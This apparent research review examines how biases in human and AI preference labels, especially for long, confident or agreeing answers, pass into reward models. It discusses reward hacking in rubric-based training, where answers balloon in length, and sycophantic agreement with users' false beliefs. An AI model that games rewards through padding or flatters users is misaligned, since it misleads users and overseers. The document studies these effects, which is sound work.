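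Yang and colleagues note that quality in law often lies in edge cases and attention to detail, which take space, so they avoid calling the 66% a length bias. Still, the lawyers responded strongly to length, or to something that came with it, despite their professional expertise.

### What rewriting changes besides length

Yang and colleagues generated a new answer, whereas *Judging the Judges* (2026) edited existing ones. It tested five AI judges by either padding an answer, mostly with filler, or cutting it short. A judge that scores only on length should prefer the padded version to the original, while one that scores only on quality should be neutral or prefer the original. Both should prefer the original to the truncated version, so truncation alone cannot distinguish them. Claude came closest to the quality-only pattern, as it slightly preferred originals to padded versions and had 96%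 accuracy on the truncation test.

The padding test separates length from substance well, but long answers in real preference data usually add examples, caveats or steps rather than filler. A rater could reject every padded answer in an experiment and still reward length in ordinary work, where it is harder to tell which details matter. The same caution applies to people's judgments of counterfactual pairs.

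Editing can also change things the researcher meant to leave alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* by filling film reviews with typos and having GPT-4o change whether a review began with a vowel, which should not affect its score. One review's score from a reward model rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. They solve this by rewriting the text again to restore the original feature, then comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite of this review also scored −5.6, so the apparent effect of the vowel disappeared.

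When Reber and colleagues applied this method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than in a simple comparison of the average scores of long and short answers. They suggest that length bias may be "mainly an artifact" of such comparisons. They tested reward models, not raters, but long and short answers differ in ways other than length no matter who judges them.

The method assumes that unwanted changes are the same in both directions. That is plausible for typos, which GPT-4o corrects either way, but less so for length, because shortening an answer deletes facts and a model that lengthens it again has to invent or recall new ones.

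### How much of the advantage goes with length

Three of these studies measured human choices both with and without some adjustment for length, so their results can be put on one scale. The table shows how many percentage points each win rate is above 50%.

| Study | Raters | Adjustment | Before | After | Share associated with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Paid contractors | Regression | 20.0 | 15.0 | 25% |
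| Hu and colleagues, detailed answers | Researchers and technology professionals | Matched references | 11.6 | 6.0 | 48% |
| Yang and colleagues | Lawyers | Longer version of the weaker answer | 20.3 | 7.0 | 66% |

The three shares measure different quantities, since the tasks and length gaps differed. Each includes any effect of the useful content that comes with extra words. If that content helped the longer answers win, the raters' taste for length itself was smaller than the last column suggests. Some advantage remained in each study after the adjustment, although the lawyers' results are compatible with only 6% of the original advantage remaining.

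An independent measure of quality would help show whether longer answers win because they are better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with scores on a rubric that included items critical to patient safety. Preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to score lower on those items. By that standard, quality does not explain why longer answers won. They may still have been clearer or more informative in ways the rubric did not cover, and whether choosing them was a mistake depends on how much those qualities should count relative to safety.

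## How working conditions affect what raters reward

Some raters earn a fixed sum for each comparison, few know every subject that comes up, and looking up a claim takes time. If these conditions push raters towards long or confident answers, developers could reduce part of the resulting skew in the labels by organising the work differently. But if raters simply like such answers, better conditions would leave most of the skew in place.

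### The shortcut hypothesis

According to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, raters look for ways to make their task easier, so they are more likely to judge by fluency or complex language than by factual accuracy, which takes more effort to check. Raters can see at a glance whether an answer is long, tidy or confidently worded, but checking its claims means finding and reading sources. By this argument, raters who are short of time, knowledge or motivation check less, but they still have to choose, so they treat the visible features as signs of quality.

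Favoring fuller and firmer answers can be sensible if such answers are usually better, but it fails when the better-presented answer has weaker content. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) asked raters with relevant education to score seven language models' answers to 300 questions about climate change. ChatGPT scored highest for style, clarity and correct language, but GPT-4 beat it on accuracy, specificity, completeness and the handling of uncertainty, so a rater who judged by presentation would have chosen ChatGPT despite its weaker content.

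The hypothesis predicts that preferences for surface features will shrink if raters have more time, know the subject better, are told to focus on the facts, or have tools that make checking easier. For example, if the more confident answer in every pair is wrong, a rater who checks the facts in one pair out of five and otherwise goes by tone will pick the wrong answer 80% of the time. With enough time to check four pairs out of five, the same rater will pick it 20% of the time. A rater who values a confident tone above accuracy will pick it every time, no matter how much time they have.

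The effect of time pressure is less clear for length, because reading a long answer takes work. A hurried rater might take length as a sign of care, or might prefer the answer that is quicker to read. A rater with more time might find useful details in the longer answer that a hurried one would miss, so more time could strengthen the preference for length for good reasons.

### How long it takes to judge substance

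Bulian and colleagues found that raters generally took longer to score an answer's content (accuracy, specificity, completeness and uncertainty) than its presentation (style, clarity, language and tone), even though they scored presentation first and so were already familiar with the answer when they scored its content.

This fits the claim that presentation is quicker to judge, but part of the difference has another explanation. The models scored lower on content than on presentation, and raters had to say what was wrong when they gave a low score, which takes time. Even among scores that needed no explanation, lower ones took longer. So the extra time may partly reflect the faults in the answers rather than the difficulty of judging content.

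The timings also leave out most of the work of checking facts. Bulian and colleagues let raters consult outside sources briefly but advised them against extensive research, and gave them AI-written critiques with quotations from Wikipedia. Raters scored accuracy faster than the other three content criteria, although a thorough accuracy check should take the longest. The difference in time between judging presentation and verifying claims is therefore probably larger than the measured gap.

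### What raters read and skip

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied how raters read by blurring the text of 1,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF and recording which words the raters uncovered with the mouse. They recruited 300 raters online and paid each one $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs, so that three raters judged each pair.

On average, raters uncovered 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompt. Some skipping is expected, since readers pass quickly over words such as "the", but the skipped words clustered towards the ends of answers, and raters skipped more words in the answers they went on to reject. De Langis and colleagues conclude that people often decide before they have finished reading.

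A rater who stops early can still see how long the answer is, because the unread text is blurred but takes up the same space on the screen. An answer could therefore get credit for thoroughness from text the rater never read. De Langis and colleagues did not compare how often thorough and less thorough readers chose the longer answer, which would test this. Their data are also consistent with raters stopping for a good reason, such as an answer whose first two sentences miss the point of the question. Pairs of raters who agreed had uncovered about the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57%), so the skipping did no obvious harm.

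*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) compared the time raters spent with the length of the texts in MultiPref, the dataset in which experts and non-experts labelled the same pairs. The median of the raters' individual correlations was 0.47. Longer texts tended to take longer, but far from consistently, and the paper suggests that raters may skim or skip parts of them. The correlation does not measure how much raters skim, because the recorded times also cover other work, such as stating how strong the preference was, judging each answer's helpfulness and truthfulness, and giving reasons.

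Speed is a poor guide to how carefully raters work, so developers can't reliably spot shortcuts by looking for fast raters. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, raters who disagreed read more slowly than raters who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315), probably because difficult pairs take longer. Kaufmann and colleagues tried training reward models to treat a rater's quicker choices as stronger preferences. These models scored 47.2% on a standard benchmark, no better than models given random preference strengths (47.7%) and worse than ordinary reward models (52.6%).

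A small study of fiction suggests the same. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters each compared 60 pairs of stories, with each story about 450 words long. The fastest rater took a median of 108 seconds per pair, and the slowest took 418. Reading both stories in 108 seconds requires a speed of about 500 words a minute, with no time left for scoring. Yet leaving out the fastest rater changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the much slower ones.

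### Errors that raters miss in confident answers

The best evidence that raters use confidence as a shortcut comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and uncertain. Raters, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

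| Hidden instruction on tone | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, yet raters marked the fewest in them. Raters marked errors at about 57% of the rate the researchers found in cautious answers, 21% in answers with no instruction on tone, and 9% in authoritative ones.

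The raters earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error and score their overall quality, which left little time to look up claims on Wikipedia.

These raters were asked whether the answer contained a factual error, so they were not simply expressing a taste for confident prose. Someone can enjoy a firm tone and still recognise a false statement, but liking an answer may make its errors harder to see. In an earlier experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced an answer with one written for a different prompt. Raters marked more factual errors in these misplaced answers, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people's first impression of an answer influences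 their more specific judgments. A taste for confidence could have the same effect, so it may be harder to separate from the use of confidence as a shortcut than the hypothesis assumes.

Besides differing in tone, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, so a hurried rater had less to check. The researchers excluded refusals, which were much more common under the cautious instruction, but they could not remove the differences in length and number of claims. Counterfactual pairs that made identical claims in two tones would better isolate the effect of tone. The researchers also used their own marks as the standard for true errors, and they acknowledge that these marks are not strictly unbiased.

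Technical language did not have the same effect. Raters found factual errors in 4.4% of answers written in complex language and 5.1% of those written in simple language, while the researchers found them in 18.6% and 25.0%. The gap between raters and researchers was somewhat narrower for the complex answers. If people reward jargon, these results give no reason to think they do so because it hides factual errors. Complex language did seem to hide repetition, which raters found in 3.2% of the complex answers and the researchers in 15.2%.

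The errors raters miss matter for training only if missing them affects which answer raters prefer. Raters' scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but the researchers point out that good answers may simply come across as more assertive. They also found that factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. This could be because raters seldom notice factual errors, or because they notice them and don't mind much.

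### More time, knowledge and help

A direct test of the shortcut hypothesis would randomly assign raters to different time limits, give them the same pairs of answers, and compare how often each group chose the longer or more confident one. The timing studies above all instead recorded how long raters chose to spend, which depends on the rater and on the difficulty of the pair.

Time limits do affect other kinds of judgment. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which participants judged whether someone had broken a rule, going by either its wording or its purpose. Participants who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the wording than those who had to answer within four seconds. Time pressure therefore changed the standard people applied, which is the kind of change the shortcut hypothesis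 requires. But the participants who waited also had to justify their answers in writing, so the delay may not fully explain the difference. Judging whether a rule was broken is also very different from judging chatbot answers.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) made a closer comparison in *Same Words, Different Judgments* by randomly assigning people to read answers or hear the same words spoken. Listeners had to play each answer to the end before rating it, so they could not skim. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the same increase in length went with a smaller rise for listeners (3.5 points on a 100-point scale) than for readers (4.9 points).

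This difference is in the direction we would expect if skimming makes people rely on length, but most of the effect remained when nobody could skim. The evidence for the difference is also weak (p = 0.045), and listening differs from reading in other ways. A listener cannot see how long an answer is and may find a long one tedious. The two groups preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, so changing how people take in an answer evidently changes more than how much of it they read.

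Expertise seems to make only a modest difference to the preference for length. The experts in MultiPref had graduate degrees in the relevant field, yet they favoured the longer answer almost as strongly as the non-experts did. The practising lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH* also responded strongly to length. These comparisons are evidence against lack of knowledge as the main cause. They are much weaker evidence against lack of time, because experts can be as short of time as anyone else and a degree does not make searching for sources any faster.

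The evidence on instructions is indirect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, some raters had to check for a list of specific errors before giving an overall score. Their scores tracked those errors more closely than the scores of raters who saw no list, and the researchers conclude that the list primed them. Part of the difference would appear even without priming, since a rater's overall score should match the errors that rater marked better than the errors someone else marked. The researchers also did not report whether the list reduced the effect of tone or length on scores.

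Checking tools help people find faults. Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 questions and answers, each containing one deliberate problem, and had their raters look for it with and without the AI-written critiques. A majority of raters found the problem in 18 of the 30 answers without the critiques and in 23 with them. The test was small, and the problems included faults of style as well as fact, but raters with a relevant education who had passed an admission test still missed many of them without help. The experiment did not test whether such tools also weaken the preference for confident or long answers.

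### Which errors averaging removes

Individual ratings are unreliable whatever the conditions. Broukhim and colleagues estimated the reliability of a single text rating at 0.241, which means that only about 24% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers. The rest came from differences between raters and from noise. Averaging helps, according to a standard formula for the reliability of the mean of *k* ratings:

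$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}.$$

If one rater has a reliability of $R_1 = 0.241$, three raters together have a reliability of 0.49 and nine have 0.74, which is about what Broukhim and colleagues found with nine raters. Large preference datasets usually have only one label per pair.

Raters are also inconsistent with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that there were no ties and that raters were equally unsure about every pair, a rater who picks their usual favourite with probability *q* makes the same choice twice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 0.68 when *q* is 0.8. About one label in five would then go against the rater's usual preference.

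Inconsistency like this cannot explain a label skew, because random errors move the recorded share towards 50%. If people would pick the longer answer in 70% of pairs but one label in five flips at random, the recorded share is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. Errors can create a skew only if they favor one kind of answer over the other.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set this out in a simple model. Let $p_0$ be the probability that raters choose a certain kind of answer under good conditions, *f* the fraction of labels that come from raters working under bad ones, and δ the change those conditions cause. The share in the whole dataset is then

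$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

To apply the model to hurry and length, suppose that raters with enough time have no preference for length, so $p_0$ is 50%. If 40% of labels come from hurried raters, and hurry makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the longer answer, the longer answer is chosen in 56% of comparisons, close to the 55.7% in WebGPT. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a skew of this size does not require most raters to take shortcuts.

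Collecting more labels would make the 56% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 50%. Independent errors centred on the true preference average out, but an error that most hurried raters share does not. Raters can share an error without influencing one another if the same pressure moves each of them in the same direction.

If raters on the same team also make similar errors for other reasons, such as a shared supervisor or schedule, the dataset contains less information than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in teams of 200. If teammates' labels have a correlation of 0.1, these raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes a skew harder to measure but does not change its expected size.

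Common quality checks would miss a shortcut that raters share. Developers often measure agreement between raters, but raters who all trust a confident tone will agree with one another. Attention checks catch only people who are not reading at all. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, raters gave the misplaced answers lower marks more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention, yet raters recruited in the same way missed most of the factual errors. Testing a reward model on held-out labels from the same raters would also miss the shortcut, because the test labels contain the same error.

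### Whether strain changes raters' preferences

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model concerns a different working condition, emotional strain. They propose that raters who spend long periods with distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that move on to practical advice. If enough raters shifted this way, a reward model would learn to favour validation. This hypothesis is more relevant to sycophancy than to length or confidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a plan for testing it but report no results.

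Research and press reports describe low pay, insecure contracts, high volumes of work and little psychological support. Most of this evidence concerns content moderators and people who label harmful material. Public sources do not show how often the same people also compare chatbot answers, or whether strain from one task carries over to another. People comparing chatbot answers could also be exposed to harmful material when prompts concern abuse, violence or self-harm.

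The planned pilot study would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, to three successive versions of one open model. It would measure features of the answers, such as how early they offer validation and how much validation they give per piece of advice. Differences between the versions could have many causes besides rater strain, including a developer's deliberate choice of a warmer style. For this model, GPT-4o rather than human raters rated the new preference pairs used in training. The pilot can therefore show whether the measurements work, but not whether strain affects raters.

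To get evidence about the raters, researchers would have to track their choices over time. Broukhim and colleagues found that people worked faster as a session went on while their average ratings stayed the same, but the sessions had only about 20 trials and used harmless material. A steady average could also hide a growing reliance on length. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct prediction is that the preference for unconditional validation grows with a rater's total exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records of who rated what and when, which developers and their vendors rarely publish. Developers could use the same records to check whether raters choose long or confident answers more often as they speed up.

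## What changes when an AI or a rubric replaces the rater

Many reward models learn from labels that no person chose. If a preference for long answers persists in such data, hurried or inexpert raters cannot be its direct cause there. In the RLCD dataset, for example, the chosen answers tended to be longer even though no rater labelled them. Raters may still cause the same bias in the datasets they did label.

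Labels from AI judges are harder to interpret than RLCD's because the judges learned from text that people wrote, and their developers often trained them further on human preferences. An AI judge that picks the longer answer may have learned to do so from human raters. Finding the same bias in AI labels is therefore weak evidence against raters as its source. A stronger bias in the AI labels is more informative, because copying alone would not explain the difference unless the people who trained the judge preferred length more than the raters it is compared with.

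Learning from human text does not determine whether an AI judge prefers longer or shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* found that most of its five AI judges favoured longer answers overall, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. All five learned from large amounts of human writing, so the difference probably comes from choices their developers made.

### AI and human labels on the same answers

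Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge pairs from HH-RLHF that people had already labelled. The models usually agreed with the rater who had chosen the longer answer, but much less often with the rater who had chosen the shorter one. The researchers measured the difference as

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{model disagrees} \mid \text{rater chose shorter}) - P(\text{model disagrees} \mid \text{rater chose longer}).$$

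The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

A model can have a positive value without favoring length more than people do. Zhao and colleagues found that raters chose the longer answer in 58% of HH-RLHF test pairs. A model that also picked the longer answer 58% of the time, but independently of the raters, would disagree with them in 58% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and 42% of the pairs where they chose the longer one. Its bias would be the difference, 0.16. GPT-4's value is about twice that. If we ignore ties and assume that raters also chose the longer answer in 58% of the pairs in Saito and colleagues' sample, GPT-4 must have picked it in roughly 66% to 72% of them.

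Random errors in the human labels may explain part of this gap. If one label in five goes against the rater's usual preference, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested, a recorded 58% would be about 63% without the errors. The thresholding effect may explain more of it. Saito and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from human feedback to use length as a rule of thumb.

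In other comparisons the gap is small or reversed. In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo favoured wordier answers only slightly more often than the non-experts did. In the study by Hu and colleagues, people penalised concise answers more than GPT-4 did, but one example goes the other way. When asked whether a tweet was offensive, one model wrote more than 500 words about context and nuance. GPT-4 preferred that answer, while people chose a much shorter one.

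AI and human raters can also reach matching totals for different reasons. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model can reproduce the overall spread of human ratings without learning what drives people's decisions in particular cases. A model that consistently leans in one direction can even match the human median by accident. GPT-4 Turbo and the non-experts in MultiPref may therefore have favoured length about equally often but in different pairs.

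Older models relied on some surface cues that people did not use. In *Under the Surface* (2024), GPT-3's preferences between sentences correlated with a simple score based on their individual words, while human preferences did not. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) found that models prioritized some properties of a text differently than people did. The models were closer to people when judging text than when writing it, so the length of a model's own answers is a poor guide to how it will label other answers.

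Among more recent work, *AudioJudge* (2025) comes closest to testing length bias. It used a spoken version of Chatbot Arena data and looked at pairs with tied human ratings, about 20% of the total. Every AI judge tested favoured the longer answer in these pairs. This fits with AI judges favouring length more than people do, but some ties happen by chance, so people with a slight preference for longer answers would probably also favour them if they voted on the same pairs again.

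*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared people with newer AI judges, using the same win-rate measure as Movva and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave about four percentage points less credit than people did for fulfilling a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing it. The other models were closer to people here. Because the measure holds length constant, the comparison cannot show whether the newer judges favor longer responses more than people do.

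*Reward Bias Substitution* notes in an appendix that estimates of how much the same reward model relies on length can change depending on whether people or AI judges labelled the answers used to measure it. A length correction fitted to AI labels may also relate to sycophancy differently from one fitted to human labels, so the paper advises against treating the two as interchangeable.

Human labels do not provide a single baseline either. One rule cited in the appendix, which prefers neutrality over information, matched 58.0% of the PRISM labels it applied to but only 40.8% of those from Chatbot Arena. In a study also cited there, three psychiatrists scored the same answers using the same rubric. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores was between 0.09 and 0.30, and their consistent differences were traced through interviews to incompatible clinical frameworks. Any gap between human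 and AI labels therefore depends on which people and which models produced them.

### How a rubric can reward length

Some developers do without preference labels altogether. They write a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and have an AI model called a verifier decide which criteria an answer meets. If every weight is positive, the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

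$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier marks the answer as meeting it and 0 otherwise. The formula has no term for length, and nobody compares a long answer with a short one.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 during medical training. To find out why, they had a language model sort 12,956 rubric criteria into those that require something to be present and those that require something, such as an error, to be absent.

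| | Presence criteria | Absence criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "Lists at least three symptoms of X" | The answer contains no medically incorrect statements |
| Share of rubric weight | 90.2% | 8.6% |
| Met before training | 27.6% | 51.6% |
| Met after training | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Correlation with answer length | 0.525 | −0.005 |

An extra paragraph can help an answer meet another presence criterion, but it rarely makes the answer fail one it already meets. Under a rubric with nine presence criteria and one absence criterion, each worth 10 points, a paragraph with a 30% chance of meeting one more presence criterion and a 10% chance of introducing the answer's first error gains 3 points on average and loses 1. Once the answer contains an error, further errors don't lower its score. Training will therefore favour longer answers until few presence criteria are left to meet.

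A rubric can reward long answers even if the people or models that wrote it don't prefer them. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Their training rubrics came from a collection generated largely by automated means, but presence criteria also carry most of the weight (76.1%) in the medical benchmark HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians.

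This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. The researchers calculated the correlations by following each prompt's answers through eight stages of training. Length and the share of presence criteria met both rose over those stages, and two quantities that rise together will correlate even if neither affects the other. Something else in the training could have lengthened the answers, and the longer answers would then have met more criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link as correlational and suggest changing the weights of the criteria as a next step. The explanation would have much better support if answers grew less under a rubric with more weight on absence criteria.

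In the same experiment, the AI judges' verdicts depended heavily on their instructions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before training. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%, and rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate and far less concise. However, the instructions for the second comparison said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer, so this result does not show that the three models dislike length by default.

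An assistant's answers can grow longer during rubric training, without any preference labels. But rubric rewards differ too much from conventional reward models to show how much of those models' length bias comes from their labels. Rubrics do suggest another way for length bias to enter human labels. If written guidelines list many things to include and few to avoid, a rater who follows them carefully may choose the longer answer.

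### Who labelled the Skywork collection

Research on reward model bias often relies on public datasets that people may not have labelled. The Skywork preference collection, which developers have used to train several highly ranked reward models, is a clear example. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists 81,973 pairs from seven datasets, which its table groups into four sources.

| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided which answer was preferred |
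|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | Scores from ArmoRM, an earlier reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | Helpfulness scores from people |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | A rule about refusing or complying |

The Magpie data are entirely synthetic. A language model wrote each prompt and five answers to it, and the answers with the highest and lowest ArmoRM scores became the chosen and rejected ones. The Skywork team also used ArmoRM's scores to select which pairs to keep. They noticed that answers from a small Llama model often scored higher than those from much larger models, and suspected that ArmoRM was biased. To compensate, they subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores during selection. This adjustment affected which pairs were kept, but ArmoRM's scores still determined which answer in each pair was labeled better.

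OffsetBias is a dataset designed to counter biases such as the preference for length. Its rejected answers look well-formed but contain specific errors. Any skew in these pairs reflects the dataset's design at least as much as a judge's preferences.

The paper lists the annotators of WildGuardMix as human, but it describes preference pairs that the Skywork team built by rule. The original data contain labels for whether a prompt is harmful and whether an answer refuses it. The team marked refusals as preferred for harmful prompts and compliance as preferred for harmless ones, then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of its reward model already ranked correctly. No rater had to decide which of the two answers was better written or more useful.

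That leaves HelpSteer2, in which people scored answers for helpfulness and four other attributes. Skywork treated the answer with the higher helpfulness score as the chosen one in each pair. Human judgements of quality therefore determined fewer than one in eleven labels across the collection. Skywork later removed about 5,000 pairs because their prompts overlapped with a benchmark, but this raised the human share only to about 9%.

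Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that more than half of the labels in the mixture of datasets examined in *RRM* came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Skywork's next series of reward models learned from 26 million pairs, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) credits their curation to "human-AI synergy", so those labels should not be treated as purely human either.

Calling all of Skywork's labels "human" can lead readers to blame raters for a skew that raters could not have produced. Even if people had chosen the longer answer in every HelpSteer2 pair, and the other pairs had no length skew, the longer answer would win only 54.4% of comparisons in the whole collection. Any skew above that must come partly from ArmoRM, GPT-4 or the way the pairs were built.

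The second mistake is to overlook amplification that happened before the latest round of training. Suppose raters prefer the longer answer 55% of the time, but ArmoRM picks it 65% of the time. A new reward model that is trained on ArmoRM's labels and reproduces the 65% shows no amplification relative to those labels. A researcher who believes the labels are human will conclude that people prefer the longer answer 65% of the time, although ArmoRM added 10 of the 15 points above chance.

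## What theory predicts a reward model will inherit or exaggerate

To judge whether a reward model has exaggerated a bias, we need to know what a faultless reward model would have learned from the same labels. The answer is mathematically clear if data and network capacity are unlimited. Real training falls short of that ideal, and some of the shortfalls add weight to surface features.

### What a perfect fit reproduces

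Take two answers to one prompt, A and B, and let *p* be the share of people who would choose A. If the reward model gives A a probability *q* of winning, its average loss on this pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=h(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term on the right, $h(p)$, is the loss that remains because people disagree, and no model can remove it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. With unlimited labels, and a network that can give any answer any score, training can bring the second term to zero for every pair. The scores then satisfy

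$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The reward model therefore learns any systematic preference in the labels. In the earlier calculation, for example, WebGPT's 55.7% became a length bonus of 0.23. A shortcut that many raters share affects the scores in the same way as a considered preference.

This result holds only if the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which log-odds add. If response A beats B 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time (log-odds of 2). Real choices may break this rule. People might prefer A to B for its detail, B to C for its tone and C to A for its accuracy, and no model that gives each response a single score can represent such a cycle.

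### The tilt towards agreement

Shapira and colleagues apply this reasoning to sycophancy. For a prompt that implies a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Comparing two agreeing answers reveals nothing about how raters value agreement, so only mixed pairs matter. They define the mixed-pair bias statistic as

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1}\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P_x(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P_x(y_1\succ y_0)}\right],$$

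where $y_1$ is an agreeing answer to prompt *x*, $y_0$ is a correcting one, and $P_x(y_1\succ y_0)$ is the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing one. The averages run over answers from the model before optimisation. Their Theorem 4 states that, if the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers have the higher mean score exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. The proof averages the equation for $r_A-r_B$ over all mixed pairs, which also shows that the gap in mean score equals $B(x)$.

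Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower mean reward than correcting answers, so the label skew and $B(x)$ can have opposite signs. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so their mean reward is lower.

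The statistic can also be positive for prompts on both sides of an argument. Raters who favour agreement may prefer an answer that backs the user, whether the user calls a policy a disaster or a triumph. Balancing the opinions in a dataset would not remove this preference.

Theorem 5 covers choices that do not quite fit the Bradley–Terry model. If all the choice probabilities on mixed pairs, true and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the model's probabilities are wrong by ε on average, then

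$$\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\;\ge\;B(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

The guarantee is weak for small biases. With δ = 0.1, an average error of two percentage points subtracts 0.22 from the right-hand side, so a tilt of 0.23 keeps the bound just above zero. An error of three points subtracts 0.33, and for the same tilt the theorem no longer guarantees that the reward leans the same way as the labels.

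Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which the reward model leans the opposite way from its labels. The average log-odds in the labels favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores are on average 0.07 lower for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Most of the labels' tilt towards agreement comes from one pair, in which the agreeing answer beats the correcting one 98% of the time. If the two groups are swapped, the reward model favours agreement although the average log-odds oppose it. So even unlimited data does not ensure that a reward model reproduces people's preferences when one score per answer cannot represent their choices.

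Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because they like supportive replies or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as on Chatbot Arena, because the rater then holds whatever misconception the prompt contains. They expect such data to produce more sycophantic reward models than data from independent raters, but they have not tested this. A researcher could ask prompt writers and strangers to judge the same pairs. If the prompt writers favoured agreement more often, that would support the conjecture, although it might also happen because people enjoy support more when it is directed at them.

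### When optimisation increases a behaviour

A tilt in the reward affects an assistant's behaviour only through policy optimisation. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 if it does not. For the ideal result of RLHF training at strength β, Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}.$$

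The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive if answers with the behaviour tend to have larger values of $e^{\beta r}$. When β is small, the right-hand side is approximately β Cov(*g*, *r*). Weak optimisation therefore increases a behaviour if answers with it have a higher mean score than answers without it.

The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model shows the behaviour. If it does so with probability *p*, the covariance contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half and about 0.01 when *p* is 1%. So if a model almost never accepts a false belief, weak optimisation will only slightly increase how often it does, even if the reward favours agreement.

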